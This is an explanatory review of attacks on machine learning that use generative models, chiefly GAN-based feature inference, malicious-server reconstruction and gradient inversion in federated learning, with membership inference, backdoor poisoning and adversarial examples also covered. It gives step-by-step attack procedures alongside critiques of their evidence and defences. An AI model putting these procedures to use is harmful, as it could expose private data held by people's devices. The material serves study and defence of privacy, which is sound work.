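# GANs as tools for membership inference, backdoor and adversarial attacks on machine learning

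## GANs, federated learning and the four kinds of attack

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one of them learns to produce realistic data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, and engineers have since used it to generate pictures, speech and music. An attacker can also use a GAN to test whether a particular person's record helped to train a model, reconstruct what private training data look like, hide unwanted behaviour in a model, or make inputs that a model misreads. Much of the research on these attacks concerns federated learning, a way of training one shared model on many people's data without collecting the data in one place.

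### Generator and discriminator

The generator, G, turns random numbers z (the noise) into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes a sample x and outputs the estimated probability that x came from the real data and not from G. Training alternates between D and G. The algorithm first gives D a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D's parameters (the numbers that determine what a network computes) so that real samples score higher and generated ones lower. Then it holds D fixed and adjusts G so that G's samples score higher.

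G receives only the direction in which changing its output would raise D's score, not the real data. Anyone who has a network that can serve as D can therefore train a generator without having the data that network was trained on, and several attacks depend on this.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single objective:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_{x∼p_data}[log D(x)] + E_{z∼p_z}[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

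Here p_data is the distribution of the real data, p_z is the distribution of the noise, and E is an average. The term with log D(x) grows as real samples score closer to 1, and the term with log(1 − D(G(z))) grows as generated samples score closer to 0. Training adjusts D's parameters to raise the total and G's to lower it. Early in training, D rejects generated samples with near certainty and the second term gives G almost no gradient to learn from, so programmers usually train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

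For any fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator. Write p_g for the distribution of generated samples. At a single point x, the score D(x) contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose that images like x make up 3% of the real data and 1% of the generator's output. Then D*(x) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Among 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, about 30 real images and 10 generated ones look like x, so three in four are real. If the generator improves until such images also make up 3% of its output, the score falls to 0.5. When the real and generated shares match for every x, p_g equals p_data and even the best discriminator does no better than chance.

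D* compares how common a kind of sample is in two distributions, and it doesn't reveal which individual records were in the training set. In practice, a discriminator that passes many times over a finite dataset can memorise it, and then it scores its training records higher than equally typical records it was not trained on. Generators have a characteristic failure called mode collapse, which Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe as producing a few high-scoring samples instead of the full variety of the data. A collapsed generator can still produce enough convincing images to fill a figure, so a few good images are weak evidence that an attacker has learned a whole distribution.

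*Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) introduced the conditional GAN, which feeds an extra input y, such as a class label, to both the generator and the discriminator. The user can then choose what kind of sample to generate. Mirza and Osindero, for example, generated handwritten digits by label.

### One round of federated learning

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving training data on phones and tablets and sending the model to those devices instead. Each device is a client, and a central server coordinates them.

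1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, M_t.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data, for one or more passes.
3. Client k sends back an update u_k, the difference between its trained copy and M_t. The data stay on the device.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

M_{t+1} = M_t + (1/N) Σ u_k

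N is the number of clients in the round. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) use this plain average in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the training examples, n_k/n, which gives the same result when all clients hold the same number of examples.

The averaging arithmetic determines what each party can see. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients send updates of +0.06, 0.00 and −0.03. The average is +0.01, so the new value is 0.51. The server sees all three updates and knows who sent each. The first client sees only the change from 0.50 to 0.51. It can multiply that change by three and subtract its own +0.06 to find that the other two updates add up to −0.03, but it can't work out each one separately. With only two clients in the round, the same method would reveal the other client's update exactly.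 Averaging also divides each client's influence by N, the number of clients, which makes it harder for an attacker acting as a client to steer the model.

In federated learning, the training data stays on the user's device, but the updates the device sends can still reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple language model that represents text by the words it contains. The non-zero entries of its update show exactly which words the user typed. They judged summed updates from a dense neural network to be harder to attack, but granted that attacks were still possible.

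### What the attacker gets, and when

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training set. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) formulates this as a test between two hypotheses, H0: x ∉ D_train and H1: x ∈ D_train, where x is the record and D_train is the hidden training set. The attacker uses the trained model as evidence. The attack usually takes place after training, but a participant in federated learning can also run it during training. It works because models tend to fit their training records better than new ones. Membership alone can reveal private information. For example, if a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

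In feature inference, the attacker obtains an image or a set of attribute values that reveals something about the private data, without needing a record to start from. In federated learning, this can happen during training because the attack uses the successive models and updates. One of the first malicious uses of a GAN, by Hitaj and others, was a feature inference attack.

Researchers use the term "model inversion" inconsistently. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that much the same attack is called model inversion, reconstruction or feature inference, and that some researchers use "model inversion" for attribute inference, which means filling in one hidden field of a partly known record. The term can also obscure how much leaked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards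 and Technology (NIST), defines model inversion as reconstructing class representatives, which are samples that resemble the training data of a class without reproducing any record in it. A typical face for the label "person 7" is a serious leak if every image under that label shows one person, whereas a typical handwritten 3 reveals very little.

Poisoning changes the model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters directly, which a federated client can do by sending a false update. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, while a backdoor affects only certain inputs. Vassilev and colleagues count BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the trained classifier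 then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels, so each poisoned example still looks correctly labelled to a person who checks it. This is a more realistic assumption about the attacker, but the attack typically needs more poisoned examples.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a deployed model give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. With images, the change is usually small enough that a person still sees the original object but the classifier mislabels it. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Adversarial examples are easy to confuse with backdoors because both involve altering an input after deployment. But a backdoor's trigger works only because the attacker also interfered with training, whereas an adversarial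 example exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training.

All four attacks also depend on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries or look at outputs. Vassilev and colleagues add grey-box cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. In federated learning, every participating client receives the whole global model and so has white-box access to it. How much this helps varies with the attack. The gain may be small for membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that black-box attacks do nearly as well, because a record's final loss (the model's error on it) is the strongest single sign of membership. For adversarial examples, an attacker who lacks the parameters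 can often train a substitute model, craft examples that fool it, and use them against the real target.

### The GAN as tool and the GAN as target

A GAN can be the attacker's tool or the target, and the literature often lists the two together. *BAAAN* (2020) and *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) concern backdoors planted in generative models. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) concerns extracting overall facts about a GAN's training data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. In all three, the GAN is the target. An organisation that has never built a GAN can ignore these attacks, but it may still be open to attacks made with one. An organisation that publishes a GAN is exposed to attacks on it, which a rival may carry out with much simpler tools than a GAN.

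Some attacks use one GAN to attack another. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) credits LOGAN as the first membership attack on GANs. If the attacker has the target's discriminator, the attack uses its scores to infer membership, on the assumption that an overfitted discriminator gives higher scores to the records it trained on. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) explains that an attacker without the discriminator trains an auxiliary GAN on the target's synthetic output and uses that GAN's discriminator instead.

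Surveys divide the field in different ways. Bauer and Bindschaedler separate the use of generative models in adversarial machine learning from attacks on generative models. Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, sort by purpose and note that the generator can represent either an attacker whom the discriminator resists or a defender whom the discriminator attacks. A 2023 survey with the same main title, published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers GANs as tools for attacks. Its authors knew of no earlier survey that had sorted such attacks systematically.

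### Measures of success

Readers need the base rate to interpret an accuracy figure. This is the score that guessing would reach on the same test. A coin toss gets 50% when half the test records are members, while answering "member" every time gets 80% when 80% of them are.

Even accuracy well above the base rate can mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Their average accuracy is identical, yet A exposes real people and B is practically useless. The paper also tests a real attack that labels a record a member when the model's loss on it is low. Against a classifier trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack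 reached 60% accuracy on a balanced test, but nearly all its advantage over guessing came from recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its member labels should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, the low-loss attack found 0% of members. The area under the curve, a popular measure that averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, doesn't solve this problem. More than half of it comes from false-positive rates above 50%, which no practical attacker would accept.

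A low false-positive rate still leaves open how far to trust a single "yes". That depends on how rare members are among the people whom the attacker tests. If π is the share of members, Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of flagged records that really are members:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

If half the candidates are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 83%, meaning that 83% of the records it flags are members. Its precision falls to 36% if one candidate in ten is a member, and to about 5% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues took this effect into account when they tested LiRA, a strong attack by Carlini and colleagues that compares the target with many "shadow" models trained with and without the record in question. They assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, made the attacker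 set the decision threshold without using the target's training data, and trained the target with standard precautions against overfitting. LiRA's precision often dropped substantially from near-perfect levels. The records flagged as most exposed also changed considerably from one training run to the next. Results from balanced tests on overfitted models, which many older papers report, should therefore be given less weight.

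Backdoor and adversarial attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This should be reported alongside accuracy on clean inputs, because a model too damaged to deploy can still have a high success rate. For example, a ten-class classifier that labels everything "cat" has a 100% success rate for a backdoor aimed at "cat", but 10% accuracy on a balanced clean test. Some inputs would also count as successes without any attack. Images that already show cats should therefore be excluded when measuring a "cat" backdoor, and if a model gets 8% of untouched images wrong, the success rate of an untargeted attack starts at 8% rather than zero.

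Results for adversarial examples also need to include the size of the perturbation, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the picture. Researchers use three distances to measure it. ℓ0 counts the values changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. In a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03, an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 and an ℓ0 distance of 3,072. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on all three. The first change is tiny by ℓ∞ and as large as possible by ℓ0, so a perturbation size is meaningless unless the distance is named, and success rates are comparable only at the same size on the same distance. Some generators produce adversarial examples from scratch, with no original to measure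 from, so human judges have to confirm that each sample shows what the attacker says it shows.

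## Feature inference in federated learning

In every round of federated learning, a client receives a model that other clients' data helped to train, though it never receives the data. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, used such a model to train a generator that produced pictures of digits and faces that only other participants held. They attacked a forerunner of federated learning that Shokri and Shmatikov had proposed in 2015. In that system, each participant in turn downloads some or all of the shared parameters from a server, trains on its own data, and uploads some or all of the changes.

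### A client trains a generator on the shared model

The attacker is an ordinary participant who does not control the server. All participants agree beforehand on the model's architecture and labels, and each declares the labels it will supply data for. In the simplest case, the victim declares a and b, and the attacker declares b and c. Suppose a means handwritten 3s and b means 1s. The attacker has no 3s and wants to see some. It has no real data for c either, and declares that label only to misuse it.

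1. Both participants train normally until the shared model and their local copies pass a chosen accuracy.
2. The victim downloads the shared parameters, trains on its 3s and 1s, and uploads its changes.
3. The attacker downloads the result and copies it. The copy serves as the discriminator, D.
4. The attacker trains a generator, G, to make images that D assigns to a.
5. The attacker generates a batch of these images and labels them c.
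6. The attacker adds them to its own data, trains its local model on the mixture and uploads the changes.
7. The two participants repeat steps 2 to 6 until training ends.

The copied classifier gives a probability for each label instead of a single score for realness, and the attacker uses the one for a, written D_a:

max_G E_z[log D_a(G(z))]

As in any GAN, G never sees real data, so the attacker needs no 3s of its own.

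Steps 5 and 6 make the victim reveal more. Suppose the shared model gives the victim's real 3s a 90% probability of having label a. The attacker then uploads changes from a model trained to give 3-like images label c, and the probability falls to 60%. With the usual loss function, training pushes up the correct label's output in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push grows from 0.1 to 0.4. To recover the lost accuracy, the victim's copy has to learn details that distinguish real 3s from the attacker's imitations, and those details go into the victim's next upload. In effect, the victim unknowingly does the half of the discriminator's training that needs real data.

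Hitaj and colleagues compared runs with and without the false label and found that the images were much clearer with it, even after only 50 passes over the data per participant. They also noticed that the generator began to produce good results once the shared model reached 80% accuracy. Later attacks reuse the generator to label records for membership inference and to make mislabelled data for poisoning.

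An attacker could skip the generator and adjust the pixels of a single image until the classifier assigns it to class a. This older form of model inversion often produces a pattern that the classifier labels confidently but a person can't recognise. When Hitaj and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network, the standard design for images, they got no clear digits, whereas a GAN produced legible ones. The comparison favoured the GAN because its generator trained alongside the classifier, while inversion used only the finished model. But a federated client has that advantage in practice, because it receives every version of the model.

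### Tests on digits and faces

The first tests used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The victim held the digits 0 to 4, while the attacker held 5 to 9 and used an eleventh label for its fakes. Participants exchanged the whole model in one run, uploaded only 10% of the parameters in another, and both uploaded and downloaded only 10% in a third. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that sharing fewer parameters doesn't stop the attack as long as the model still learns.

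They then tested the attack on the AT&T face dataset, which has 400 grey photographs of 40 people, ten per person. When the attacker and the victim each held photographs of 20 people, the attacker got what they call considerably good reconstructions of a victim's face. Some were noisy, especially at low upload rates, because the shared model was not very accurate on so small a dataset. The attacker also reconstructed a face in a larger run, in which 40 honest participants each held one person's photographs and the attacker held no data, training only on G's output.

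Hitaj and colleagues present their results as pictures and don't measure how close the reconstructions came. For the digits, they printed each generated image with the training image nearest to it. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so almost any legible 3 will closely resemble one of them, and the pairing can't show that G learned anything specific to the victim's 3s. The run with 41 participants is also weaker evidence that the attack scales than it seems, because participants upload in turns and the attacker's changes aren't averaged with anyone else's, however many others take part.

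### Why record-level privacy leaves the attack open

Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack against participants who used differential privacy as well. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. Let T be the noisy training procedure, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. Then for every set of outcomes O,

Pr[T(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ O]

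A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is too high to offer much protection.

The researchers argue that this guarantee protects the wrong thing. It stops an attacker from telling whether a particular photograph of Alice was in the training set, but the generator can reveal her face without breaking the guarantee by making a new picture that was never in any training set. More noise helps only by preventing the model from learning the class, because a generator can learn from any model that can recognise Alice.

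Record-level differential privacy can protect each photograph of a person well but give almost no protection to the face the photographs share. If a person has k records in a dataset, the guarantee limits their combined effect on the probability of any output to a factor of e^(kε). For ten photographs, each protected at ε = 1, that limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

The experiment adds less than the argument because it did not combine a meaningful record-level guarantee with a model that works. The attack succeeded with budgets of ε = 10 and ε = 100 for each shared parameter, but Hitaj and colleagues concede that privacy at such levels is questionable. At ε = 0.01 per parameter, both the attack and the training failed. Other training methods could bring ε down to single digits, and they argued that the attack would still work against those methods.

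They accepted that user-level differential privacy, which protects all of one participant's data as a unit, would stop the attack, but in 2017 they didn't see how to build a practical system around it. User-level privacy also conflicts with some uses. If only one participant holds a class, a model that comes out nearly the same with or without that participant can't have learned the class. This would be a problem for a face recogniser to which each person contributes only their own face.

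### Class representatives, the extra label and averaging

G learns whatever the classifier uses to recognise a class, so it produces class representatives rather than training records. Wang and colleagues, who credit the point to Melis and others, count this among the attack's main limitations. How much a representative reveals depends on how varied the class is. A representative AT&T face resembles all ten photographs of one person, while a representative handwritten 3 resembles thousands of 3s by many writers.

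In an intermediate case, Hitaj and colleagues trained a generator on the horse class of CIFAR-10, which has about 6,000 varied pictures, and imagined that the class label was a meaningless code. The generated images would tell an attacker only that the class contains animals, probably horses. In their other examples, what an attacker learns also depends on context. Medical records generated from a general practice's data may reveal nothing, but if the victim holds only cancer patients' records, the generated patients will all have cancer. The AT&T result, the most alarming one, comes from data in which each class is a single person. It therefore applies to a system that recognises people by face or voice, but much less to one that sorts everyone's photographs into "beach" and "party".

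The false label is a second weakness. Wang and colleagues object that the attacker has to add an output to the shared model, which an ordinary client cannot do. In the protocol that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, however, a participant could get the output by declaring a label. If the server fixes the labels, the attacker has to put its fakes under a label that other clients may be using correctly. In both cases the mislabelled images interfere with training. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack, the shared model's accuracy fell sharply and swung from round to round, which an alert operator would notice.

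Averaging is the larger obstacle in federated learning proper because it gives each of N clients only 1/N of the influence. If the attacker's update would raise one parameter by 0.20, it contributes only 0.20/N to the averaged change.

| Clients in the round | Attacker's share (1/N) | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | +0.10 |
| 10 | 10% | +0.02 |
| 100 | 1% | +0.002 |

The server averages the victim's response in the same way before it reaches the attacker. If only one client holds the class, the attack therefore has roughly 1/N² of the effect it would have if clients took turns: 25% with two clients, 1% with ten and 0.01% with 100. If the server picks those 100 at random from 10,000 clients, the attacker also misses 99% of rounds on average.

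Dilution weakens the attacker's influence on the global model, but the attacker still receives that model and can train a generator on it. It can also try to influence the model again in every round it joins. It could multiply its update by N to cancel the division, but the update would then be far larger than anyone else's. Hitaj and colleagues expected their attack to work equally well on Google's federated learning, though they had no access to the system. They also pointed out that secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, does not stop the attack, because the attacking client does not need to see those updates.

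Wang and colleagues tested the attack under averaging with 20 clients, where the attacker contributes 5% of the average, and the attack never converged on a face. They were promoting a rival attack and ran only one setting. Still, the result is expected given the attacker's small share, and it is better evidence about federated learning than the original run with 41 participants.

### A malicious server and mGAN-AI

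Wang and colleagues moved the attacker from a client to the server, which receives the clients' individual updates before averaging them. Their attack, mGAN-AI ("multi-task GAN for Auxiliary Identification"), is designed to reconstruct data from one chosen client, even if other clients hold the same classes.

The discriminator has the same layers as the shared model up to the last one, where it has three outputs instead of one. It estimates whether an image is real, which category it belongs to, and whether it came from the victim. The generator takes noise, a category and an identity as inputs. In the passive form of the attack, the server follows the federated protocol exactly but also takes the following steps in each round.

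1. It adds the victim's update to the current global model and loads the result into the discriminator. The sum is the victim's own trained copy.
2. For every client, it searches for images that would have produced that client's update. This is gradient inversion. The images come out rough, and the server labels them "victim" or "other".
3. It trains the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the victim's rough images from everyone else's.
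4. It trains the generator to make images that the discriminator scores as real, as the requested category and as the victim's.

The search in step 2 starts from random noise and minimises

‖u_k − u(X_k)‖ + λ·TV(X_k)

where u_k is client k's update, u(X_k) is the update that the candidate images X_k would cause, and TV is total variation, a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The constant λ sets how much smoothness counts.

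Step 3 requires real images, and the server has none from its clients. Wang and colleagues use an auxiliary dataset, and suggest the test set that an operator keeps to measure the model's accuracy. Having such a set is a realistic assumption for most tasks, but it means the attack reveals less. A test set for a 40-person face recogniser has to contain pictures of those 40 people, so a server that holds one already has their faces. The attack can still reveal what distinguishes the victim's pictures.

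In the MNIST experiment, ten clients each held 100 images from three random classes. The researchers rotated the victim's digits, and the generator produced rotated digits. In the AT&T experiment, also with ten clients, the victim held photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other clients held photographs of the same people without them. The generator drew both people with glasses, but its images of people outside the victim's data were badly distorted. These results reveal more than a class representative would, because the class alone doesn't determine the rotation or the glasses. But all the victim's images shared these features, so the results don't prove that the server recovered any individual image.

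In the active form, the server isolates the victim by sending it a separate model, which the server also uses as the discriminator. Because no other client trains this model, the server no longer needs the identity output or the rough images. The reconstructions improve, but the shared model loses a little accuracy. The separate model looks normal, and the victim has no easy way to find out that other clients received a different one.

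To compare attacks, Wang and colleagues generated 400 images with each and computed the inception score, which has a minimum of 1 and rises when a classifier labels images confidently and the images cover many labels. Active mGAN-AI scored 1.61, passive mGAN-AI 1.42, the attack by Hitaj and colleagues 1.18 and model inversion 1.01. Real photographs scored 1.55, below the active attack, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more faithful reconstruction. The score does not compare images with the victim's data, so it measures how clean the images look but not how much they reveal about that data.

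Both forms of the attack depend on individual updates. If the server received only the sum of the updates, it could not build the victim's trained copy of the model or tell the victim's rough images from those of other clients. Wang and colleagues assume that clients send their updates unencrypted. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server, which removes the passive attack's main input.

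### Recovering features from predictions

The attacks described so far concern horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold the same kind of data about different people. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, contrast this with the vertical kind, in which participants hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank might have a person's transactions and an online shop the same person's purchases. Each participant keeps its own part of the model, so the participants have to cooperate both to train it and to make each prediction. The active party holds the labels, and the passive parties contribute only features.

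Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, examined what an active party can learn from predictions alone. In their running example, a bank decides on credit card applications using its own data on age and income and a financial technology company's data on bank deposits and online shopping frequency. The paper assumes that encryption hides every intermediate step. The bank sees the trained model's parameters, its own features and the predicted probabilities.

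For some models the bank needs only algebra. A logistic regression with c classes computes a weighted sum z_k of the features for each class k and turns the sums into probabilities v_k, such that

ln v_k − ln v_j = z_k − z_j

for any two classes. The bank knows the left-hand side, all the weights and its own features, so every pair of neighbouring classes gives a linear equation in the company's features. There are c − 1 such equations. With three classes and two unknown features, the bank can solve for both. Luo and colleagues work through an applicant with deposits of 8,000 who shops online three times. From probabilities rounded to three decimals, the bank recovers 8,011.8 and 3.046.

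A neural network has no such neat solution, and there the researchers use a generator.

1. The bank collects predictions for many applicants, over weeks if need be.
2. For each applicant, it feeds the known features and some random numbers to the generator, which outputs a guess at the unknown features.
3. It runs the known features and the guesses through the shared model.
4. It compares the resulting probabilities with the ones it observed, and adjusts the generator to shrink the difference.

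The generator gets its feedback from the shared model instead of a discriminator, so this isn't strictly a GAN. Using the model's observed outputs as the target, the generator learns how the unknown features tend to relate to the known ones. The bank trains the generator on the same applicants it wants to attack, so it needs no other data about them.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the generator contributes, using a bank marketing dataset with 40% of its features hidden and all values scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack's mean squared error was 0.1216, against 0.2459 for random guesses. When they removed the generator and fitted the unknown values directly to the predictions, the error rose to 0.2862, worse than guessing, because many combinations of features give the same prediction. When they kept the generator but left the bank's own features out of its input, the error was 0.1705.

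Random guessing is too weak a baseline here. Guessing uniformly between 0 and 1 adds a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, to the mean squared error of always answering 0.5. An attacker who always answered 0.5 would therefore have an error of about 0.163, or about 0.183 if the reported guesses came from the bell-shaped distribution that the researchers also used. The generator reduces this error by a quarter to a third, compared with about half when measured against random guessing. With an error of 0.1216, its typical guess still misses by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

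Accuracy varied widely between features. The attack inferred features closely correlated with the bank's own data much more accurately than independent ones, so a bank that knows income may learn deposits fairly well and shopping habits poorly. The attack also did better against neural networks than against logistic regression or random forests, and improved as the bank collected more predictions. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal ruined the algebraic method but hardly affected the generator, which relies on overall patterns.

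### Gradient inversion with a GAN

Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct individual training records in horizontal federated learning. If a client trains for one step on one image x, its update is essentially the gradient y = F(x), the direction in which the model's parameters should move to fit that image. A curious server can compute F for any image, so it starts from noise and adjusts a candidate until F(candidate) is close to y. This works well on a small batch with no defence. When clients blur or trim their updates before sending them, many meaningless images match equally well, and the search usually ends at one of them.

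Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, restricted the search to images that a GAN can produce. Their attack, Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), uses a generator already trained on public pictures and leaves it unchanged. The server searches for the noise vector z that minimises

‖y − T(F(G(z)))‖² + λ·R(z)

where T imitates the client's defence and R keeps z within the range on which G trained. The attack has four steps.

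1. The server reads the label from the update. For a single image, the gradient at each output of the last layer equals the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct label. Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with the third label correct give 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and the negative entry gives the label away.
2. It estimates the defence from the update itself. If 90% of the entries are zero, for example, it will zero the smallest 90% of every candidate's gradient too.
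3. It searches for z by drawing many candidates, keeping those that match best and drawing the next ones near them.
4. It feeds the best z to the generator and takes the output as the reconstruction.

In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues trained a generator on the victim's model to learn a class. GGL instead starts with a generator already trained on faces or dogs, and uses the victim's update to select one of the images that generator can produce.

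Li and colleagues tested GGL on small celebrity portraits and on larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They tested it against four defences: adding noise to the gradient, limiting its size, deleting 90% of its entries, and Soteria, which prunes the part of the gradient that reveals most about the input. Four older attacks without a generator mostly returned unrecognisable images, while GGL always returned realistic ones. With noise added, GGL's portraits reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 11.1, compared with 3.1 for the best older attack. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a ten-point increase means a tenfold smaller squared error. GGL scored lower than an older attack only when the gradient's size was limited (11.2 compared with 12.7), because the older attack uses only the gradient's direction.

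A PSNR of 11.1 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 28% of the full range, so the reconstructions are not copies. Li and colleagues say that GGL didn't recover the exact face under these defences. It did recover sex, hair style and colour, skin colour, the angle of the head and the background colour. For ImageNet, the label alone determines which breed of dog the generator draws, so a correct breed is evidence only that the label leaked. The fair baseline is a random image generated by the same GAN for the same label. Only the features that match better than this baseline came from the rest of the update.

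The conditions also favoured the attacker. Each client trained for one step on one image, on a model with random starting parameters. The portrait GAN had trained on 162,000 pictures from the same collection as the victims' portraits, though not on the victims' own. The generator reconstructed unusual images poorly. One reconstruction showed the object facing a different way, and another left out a person standing beside a dog, because few of the GAN's training pictures of that breed included people. A GAN is most likely to replace the unusual parts of a private photograph with something ordinary, and those parts may be why the photograph matters.

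### Diffusion and flow matching

More recent attacks use newer generative models, such as diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time and can also clean up a damaged picture. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses one to clean up reconstructed images. The server first runs an existing gradient inversion attack on pictures of its own that resemble the client's, such as public photographs of other people if the target is a face recogniser. It then trains a diffusion model to turn the noisy results back into the originals, and applies the model while it attacks real clients. This raised similarity to the true images by up to 46% compared with the same attacks without cleaning, rather than with a GAN, as measured by DreamSim, which is designed to agree with human judgement. *GUIDE* also reconstructed images from an update computed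 over 256 images, which is far more realistic than GGL's single image.

*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) compares its attack directly with GGL. Flow matching trains a network to output the direction and distance an image should move to become more realistic. The distance is small for a natural image and large for a noisy one. The attack adjusts pixels directly, as older gradient inversion did, and adds this distance as a penalty. Unlike a GAN, the network does not restrict the search to images it can generate. The penalty pushes the candidate image towards realism, while the update determines the details.

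The comparison also included SME, a 2023 attack that uses no generative model. It estimates the states the client's model passed through during several steps of local training. Besides PSNR, the researchers report structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, PSNR | CIFAR-10, SSIM | Tiny ImageNet, PSNR | Tiny ImageNet, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
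| GGL (GAN) | 11.4 | 0.164 | 11.5 | 0.106 |
| SME (no generative model) | 18.3 | 0.560 | 15.2 | 0.423 |
| Flow matching | 20.9 | 0.621 | 15.5 | 0.444 |

GGL's images looked coherent and realistic, but Baglin and colleagues judged that they matched the class and not the private image. The pixel error supports this judgement. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a blank square in the average colour has a mean squared error of about 0.06, lower than GGL's 0.092.

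The same researchers then repeated the CIFAR-10 test with four defences. GGL's PSNR stayed between 11.4 and 12.3, while that of flow matching dropped from 20.9 to between 14.9 and 18.6. GGL's PSNR probably held steady because most of each picture came from the GAN, so damaging the update changed little, rather than because GGL is robust to the defences.

However, GGL was built for a single training step on a single image, and clients in this test trained on five batches before sending an update. Baglin and colleagues noticed that GGL's results were closer to the ground truth on single-image batches. They also ran GGL with the Adam search method, which Li and colleagues had found to fail with complex generators. The gap between 11.4 and 20.9 is therefore larger than flow matching's actual improvement over the best GAN attack.

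The generative model improves PSNR over SME, a stronger baseline, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Baglin and colleagues stress that they trained their flow model on ImageNet and so needed no data like the victim's. That is true for CIFAR-10, but Tiny ImageNet, where the gain was smaller, is drawn from ImageNet, so the attacker's training data were closely related to the victim's.

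### Exact recovery without a generator

A server that sends clients a rigged model can reconstruct their training records without a generative model. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known property of a layer in which every neuron receives the whole input. If only one record activates a neuron, the record equals the gradient of the neuron's weights divided by the gradient of its bias. For example, weight gradients of 0.6, −0.2 and 1.0 and a bias gradient of 0.2 give the record (3, −1, 5). When several records activate the neuron, the division gives a mixture of them.

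The server therefore sets the neurons' parameters so that they cut the space of possible records into parallel slices, and subtracts neighbouring gradients to see what each slice contains. In later rounds it divides the occupied slices further. It uses an algebraic test to identify slices that hold a single record, which it can then recover. On US census income data, this attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records in 11 rounds, without any auxiliary data.

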